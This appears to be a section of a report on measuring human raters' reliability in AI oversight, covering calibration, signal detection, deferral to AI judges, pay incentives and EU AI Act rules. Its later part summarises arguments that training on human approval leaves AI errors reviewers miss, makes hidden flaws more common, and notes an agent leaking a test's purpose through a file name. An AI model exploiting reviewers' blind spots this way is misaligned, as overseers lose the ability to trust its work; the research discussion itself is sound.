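Working conditions might also help identify judgements that are likely to be wrong, if strain shifts raters' preferences as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. Suppose a rater chooses the warmer of two replies 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained, and gives 30% of the labels under strain. The data will show a 56% preference for warmth, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct it. Their proposal includes no data that could test whether strain has this effect. Public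 datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier, so an employer with such records could test it more easily.

### Confidence and calibration

The employer could ask Ana how sure she is. Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026).

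Say Ana is 90% confident in 60 of her verdicts and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. She is 60% confident in another 40 and gets 26 right, or 65%. She is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. Once enough of her verdicts have been checked, her employer can correct for this by reading her "90%" as 80% and her "60%" as 65%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that such corrections can often improve calibration after the fact.

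Correcting a rater's reported confidence can't help identify her mistakes if it is no higher when she is right than when she is wrong. If Ben reports 80% confidence in every verdict and is right 80% of the time, he is perfectly calibrated, but his employer can't tell from his confidence which verdicts to recheck. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the opposite case of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. They are badly overconfident when wrong, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake.

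Researchers call this second property metacognitive sensitivity. They often measure it with an AUC that uses the person's confidence in place of a model's predictions and counts ties as half. Ana's AUC is about 0.59. If her employer rechecked the 40 verdicts she was less sure of, it would find 14 of her 26 mistakes, compared with about ten if it rechecked 40 verdicts at random.

### Sensitivity and response bias

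Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they choose one answer. An employer can use it to decide which of a reviewer's verdicts to suspect. Let H be the share of flawed changes that a reviewer rejects and F the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell flawed changes from sound ones. The value of c is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to reject changes and negative if the reviewer rejects them readily.

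In the earlier example of severity, Ana rejected 60% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, while Ben rejected 90% and 60%. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and her c is 0.51. His d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and his c is −0.77, so she is the better judge and he is the stricter one. If half the changes are flawed, 31% of Ana's approvals and 14% of her rejections are wrong, compared with 20% of Ben's approvals and 40% of his rejections. The employer should therefore be more suspicious when Ana approves and when Ben rejects.

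The two quantities also call for different remedies. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, changing the rewards for each kind of answer shifts their response bias without changing what they can perceive. A penalty for missed holes might make Ana stricter, but it wouldn't teach her to recognise them.

The distinction can change how we interpret an experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 people judged an AI model's answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups saw different explanations. The last two columns below are calculated by applying the formulas to the reported rates, counting the rejection of a wrong answer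 as a hit.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| An argument that it was right | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

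Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by d′, the full reasoning helped just as much, but it also made people more lenient. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, chance would typically move each d′ by about 0.18, so the study is too small to rank the explanations. An employer that wants its reviewers to catch flaws could plausibly worry about the rise in leniency with one-sided explanations.

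Signal detection theory can also describe confidence. A measure called meta-d′ expresses metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d′. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the information behind a person's judgements is reflected in their confidence. This adjusts for skill at the task, because people who are better at a task usually find it easier to recognise their own mistakes.

One proposal is to use both measures on people who judge debates between AI systems. The judge would rate the truth of each claim and state their confidence before choosing a winner, and another AI system would flag claims likely to exploit known biases. Nobody has tested this yet. The experimenter would have to know which claims were true, and one debate contains few claims. With ten true claims and ten false ones, chance would typically move a fairly good judge's d′ by about 0.6, so each judge would need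 many debates.

### Confidence with an AI assistant

An AI assistant might make people worse at knowing when they are wrong. The best comparison comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the second of its two experiments, 452 people answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, with one group using ChatGPT and the other working alone. The researchers offered participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

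| | With ChatGPT | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| People's own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence when right, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong, out of 100 | 83 | 73 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People using the assistant and people working alone both overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, and their confidence was an equally poor guide to which answers were right. The assistant raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so people using it were more confident when wrong than people working alone were when right. An employer whose reviewers work alone might decide to recheck every verdict below 80% confidence. If it kept that cut-off after giving them an assistant, it would miss many more mistakes.

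People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, so an employer shouldn't assume that its most AI-literate reviewers are the best at telling when they are wrong.

Other experiments mostly found that AI leaves metacognitive sensitivity about the same. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), with 704 participants, the AUC on a final test was 0.70 for the AI group and 0.75 for the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that advice improved people's work without changing the link between confidence and accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of explanation made no substantial difference to that link, though the link was stronger on one of the two tasks.

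People's confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time when working alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI model's answer. Adding the model's explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

People in that experiment were also less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer if they had been confident in their own. A changed answer therefore partly reflects earlier doubt, but it doesn't necessarily indicate an error, since switching often helped. Before using changed verdicts to estimate whether Ana is wrong, her employer should check on items with known answers whether she tends to abandon right verdicts or wrong ones.

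### Choosing between the person and the AI

When an AI judge is also available, the employer can estimate whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right on each case. In the simplest form, called deferral, the AI judge decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the others to a person.

Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind under the name hybridization. Their AI fact-checker judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and they defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. If its confidence was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise, several crowd workers judged the sentence and the majority decided. The crowd workers' verdicts were used for the 280 uncertain sentences from the tests of AI help, about 15% of the total.

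| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The method worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because the sentences that were hard for the AI weren't equally hard for people. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values gave the best results on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

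The figures also imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person judged. These confident mistakes make up about three-quarters of the best version's remaining errors. Improving the raters further would not remove these mistakes, because no rater sees them.

The cut-off also treats all raters alike. With a learner model, an employer could compare the AI's chance of being right with a particular rater's. Suppose the AI is 70% confident about a possible security hole, and its confidence is well calibrated. If Ana is right about such cases 85% of the time and Ben 60%, the employer should send the case to Ana, but keep the AI's verdict if only Ben is free. Jain and colleagues did not model individual raters. An employer that did would have to update its estimates as its raters improved.

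### How many flags are worth checking

Suppose an employer combines these signals into a detector that flags suspicious verdicts for a second reviewer, and that 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The detector's sensitivity is 70%, so it flags 70% of the wrong verdicts. Its specificity is 80%, so it does not flag 80% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
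| Right verdicts | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The detector flags a quarter of the verdicts, and 28% of the flagged ones are wrong. Most flags are therefore false alarms, but rechecking flagged verdicts is still much better than rechecking at random. The employer would expect to find 70 errors in 250 flagged verdicts but only 25 in 250 chosen at random, and would have to recheck 700 random verdicts to find 70 errors.

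Stated confidence falls between the two. If the confidence of right and wrong verdicts follows bell curves of equal width, we can work out how many errors there would be among the 250 least confident verdicts:

| How the employer chooses 250 verdicts | Errors among them | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | 10% |
| Lowest confidence, with an AUC of 0.62 | 39 | 15% |
| Lowest confidence, with an AUC of 0.75 | 57 | 23% |
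| The detector | 70 | 28% |

The first AUC comes from Fernandes and colleagues' study of people using ChatGPT, and the second from the group without AI in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Under the same assumption, the detector in the example would have an AUC of about 0.83. Some learner models have reached that AUC on students' answers, but with far more marked answers than an employer of raters is likely to have. Asking raters for their confidence takes a few seconds per verdict, so an employer should start with that and pay for a detector only if the detector finds substantially more errors.

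A rater's confidence is least useful for detecting errors that the rater doesn't know she is prone to. If Ana believes that removing quotation marks makes any query safe, she will confidently approve an unsafe query. If a learner model had data showing that she had missed several such queries, it could still flag the approval. So an employer should compare confidence and learner models on the kinds of error it most wants to catch, as well as on the total number of errors caught.

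Flags are also less useful when errors are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong, the same detector would flag 14 of them along with 196 right ones, so about 7% of the flagged verdicts would be wrong. The second reviewer also has to notice the mistake. In the original example, a reviewer who corrects 80% of the wrong verdicts flagged and wrongly overturns 5% of the right ones would fix 56 errors and add nine. If that reviewer had taken the same security course as Ana and shared her false rule, many of the flagged errors would go uncorrected.

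An employer that rechecks only flagged verdicts cannot tell how many errors the detector missed, so it should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, it would expect four errors in 100 unflagged verdicts. Finding ten would suggest about 75 errors among all 750 unflagged verdicts, in which case the detector would be catching about half of all errors instead of 70%.

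## How raters and AI systems respond to being modelled

Suppose that in March Ana's employer correctly estimates that she catches 80% of unsafe database queries. By June the estimate may be wrong even if she has neither learned nor forgotten anything. If the estimate affects her pay, she has a reason to work differently on the items that count towards it. If her verdicts train the AI system, the system will start to make different mistakes. And because Ana could lose her job over a low score, the law may limit how her employer uses the estimate.

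### What raters do when scores affect their pay

Careful work takes effort that an employer can't observe, so a rater paid a flat rate earns as much by choosing at random. Liu and colleagues, who recommended repeating items to test whether raters are careful, also studied how to base pay on the results of that test. They don't assume that raters are dishonest, since tiredness and lack of expertise produce bad labels too.

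Two ways of paying raters fall short of an ideal in which the employer sees the quality of the work directly. One pays a fixed bonus if enough of the answers to repeated items match, and the other pays in proportion to the share that match. Both get closer to the ideal as the number of repeated items grows, but proportional pay does so faster. Going from 25 repeated items to 100 would cut the shortfall to roughly 25% of its original size under proportional pay and about 42% under the fixed bonus. This result assumes that raters can vary their effort gradually. Earlier research assumed a few distinct levels of effort and found that the fixed bonus was best.

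The strength of the incentive also depends on the kind of check. In the earlier example, a careful rater gave the same answer twice 95% of the time, and careful people split 75 to 25 between two answers. For a rater who guesses on one item in five, a repeated item gives about 26 times as much information about care as an item marked by an expert. An employer that based bonuses on expert marks would therefore need far more checked items to create the same incentive.

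These results come from a mathematical model, and real raters may earn the bonus in ways it leaves out. For example, someone who always picks the longer of two answers will match every time, and so earn more than a careful rater who matches 95% of the time.

Known-answer items have a similar weakness if raters can recognise them. Suppose Ana recognises half of the planted flaws as tests because they look out of place. She catches 95% of those and 60% of the others, so she scores about 78%, although she catches only 60% of the flaws in real work. A larger bonus would give her more reason to look for the tests. The employer can avoid this by having an expert recheck a random sample of her ordinary verdicts afterwards, because she can't tell which ones will be checked.

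Paying for agreement is riskier. If Ana gets a bonus when her verdict matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, and three-quarters of her colleagues approve unsafe queries, approving one triples her chance of the bonus. Reporting a flaw that most of the team can't see would cost her money.

Raters who are supposed to represent the public face the same pressure if their employer drops them for disagreeing with its labels. Coyne calls such a process self-defeating, because it suppresses the independence that gave their judgements authority. The process could also let a company present its own preferences as the public's, and so appear less responsible for any harm. In a 2022 project, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement, although it banned a few whose data was very poor. Even there, Coyne thinks a chat channel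 for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' own judgement.

### Handing the work to an AI

A rater can also paste each item into a language model, which takes seconds and may pass most of these checks. The answers will often match when an item is repeated, and many will be right. Liu and colleagues model a rater as either judging an item carefully or picking at random, so their model doesn't cover this case. A learner model would attribute the language model's competence to the rater.

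It would also make a team's agreement misleading. In the earlier example, a majority of eleven independent reviewers caught a logic error about 92% of the time, though each recognised it only 70% of the time. If six of them secretly use the same language model, which also recognises the error 70% of the time, those six always form a majority, so the team's catch rate falls to 70%. If the language model shares training data with the system under review, it may make some of the same mistakes.

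An employer would struggle to enforce a ban on AI use by raters who work from home. It could instead build an assistant into the review tool, record when Ana uses it, and withhold it on a random share of items. It could also ask her in a short call to explain a few recent verdicts. These measures would make hidden AI use less tempting or easier to notice, but it is unclear how much they would reduce it among preference raters.

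### How training changes the mistakes that remain

Estimates of what raters understand can go out of date even if the raters behave exactly as before. Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI systems on human approval for work that people judge badly, mainly systems that do safety research on later AI systems. They expect the mistakes that remain after training to be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI doesn't deliberately deceive anyone.

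In an earlier example, training the AI system on whether its code ran cut Ana's catch rate from 75% to 53%, although she reviewed as well as before. Training on her approval could cause a similar fall in her catch rate for any kind of flaw, because it removes the examples she catches and leaves the ones she misses. So her employer couldn't solve the problem just by estimating her catch rate for each kind of flaw separately.

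The AI system still improved in that example, because the number of flaws Ana missed fell from 25 to 19. The outcome is worse when flawed work looks better than sound work. If Ana approves 90% of sound changes but 95% of changes with a certain hidden flaw, perhaps because the flawed code is shorter, training on her approval will make the flaw more common.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why past competence may be a poor guide. AI systems can make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an AI agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who is good at finding human programmers' mistakes might never think to check for that. Some AI systems' arguments may also eventually be too hard for any person to follow.

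This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. How much the problem matters depends on whether anything besides approval exposes mistakes. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Ana's mistakes may be exposed similarly when an attacker finds a security hole. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe to release, the first clear evidence of their mistake could be a catastrophe.

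The most obvious use of a learner model here would be to select and train better judges. Bowkis and colleagues support this but think it probably won't be enough, because human judgement has basic limits. They see two other options. Developers could train the AI on easier tasks and rely on its good performance carrying over to hard ones, though they can't confirm this directly unless they can judge the hard tasks. Or they could divide hard judgements into easier ones, though experts would still dispute some of these.

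Neither solution is ready, so the researchers propose experiments. In one, non-experts get different kinds of help in judging work that experts can mark reliably. In another, one team has an AI hide errors in research papers, and a second team looks for them with AI assistance. The experiments would show which errors escape which kinds of review, and could supply more realistic known-answer items.

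Ana's employer could treat each estimate as valid only for the version of the AI system whose work she was judging. After each round of training, it could have experts check a fresh random sample of her verdicts and keep the results out of the training data. If she catches a smaller share of the mistakes in new work but scores as well as before on old test items, the system's mistakes have probably changed rather than her ability. A record of what each overseer tends to miss is sensitive, and the employer should keep it from the system being trained.

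### Pay, dismissal and wrong scores

The record is sensitive for Ana too, because a manager could use it to cut her pay or dismiss her, and the record might be wrong. The pass-or-fail test described earlier wrongly fails 5% of good raters and passes 5% of bad ones. If an employer gives it to 180 good raters and 20 bad ones, about nine good raters and 19 bad ones will fail, so nearly a third of those who fail are good. If the employer repeats the test every month, a good rater has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year.

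Raters who fail a test should therefore get a second test or more training before they lose any work, as security officers at many European airports already do. An employer could also separate the records it uses for training from those it uses for pay, so that raters have less reason to hide what they don't know.

### Competence under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers both the competence of overseers and software that scores workers. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended it. The EU published the amendment on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

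The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, the most closely regulated of those the Act permits. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruiting and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) will require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It also requires developers to supply such systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These articles set no test or minimum score for competence.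 For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though this would help less if both tended to miss the same errors.

A broader duty, in force since February 2025, concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Under the Act, organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level. They now have to support its development, but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms.

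Neither duty does much to improve the quality of RLHF labels, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before an AI system goes on the market or into use, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The exemption doesn't cover Ana's case if the code-writing system is already in use, but the duty to assign competent overseers would still apply only if that system counted as high-risk.

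### When a score makes the software high-risk

The exemption for development probably wouldn't cover a learner model that an employer already uses to manage its raters. Annex III of the Act includes AI systems intended to affect the terms of someone's work, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Recital 57 extends this category beyond employees to people who provide services, so it may cover freelance raters. A statistical model that infers competence from answers could well count as an AI system, though a plain average might not.

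Examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance suggest how the Act would treat different uses of Ana's estimate:

| Use of the estimate | Closest example from the Commission | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Ana feedback in voluntary training | Quiz results that only help employees to learn | Outside this category |
| Sending security work to the highest scorers | A law firm's score for allocating cases | High-risk |
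| Adjusting her pay | A ride-hailing platform's pay multipliers | High-risk |
| Suspending her after low scores | A tutoring platform that suspends teachers with low ratings | High-risk |

The outcome is less clear if the employer only gives her verdicts less weight in training the AI. Her work and pay would stay the same, but the software would still be evaluating her performance. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that have little influence on decisions. However, the law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* that systems that profile people do not qualify, and that profiling includes automatically evaluating their work performance.

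An employer will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The text doesn't explicitly require the employer to reveal which items are tests, so Ana's employer could presumably announce that tests exist and keep them hidden among her ordinary work. The employer will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could help a rater who disputes a score.

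The EU AI Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer would have to consider this ban before using webcam video to detect bored or frustrated raters.

Telling workers about a scoring system doesn't give them a way to contest their scores. Data protection law still applies, and EU countries may pass stronger protections for workers. A formal right of appeal may still achieve little, as in the Commission's ride-hailing example, where appeals rarely change the outcome and the algorithm effectively determines what drivers earn. A useful appeal would let Ana see the code change she supposedly misjudged and explain her verdict to someone who could correct the score. If she approved a query because code elsewhere had already cleaned the input, the mistake would be in the answer key, and correcting the key would improve the estimates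 for every rater who had judged that item.
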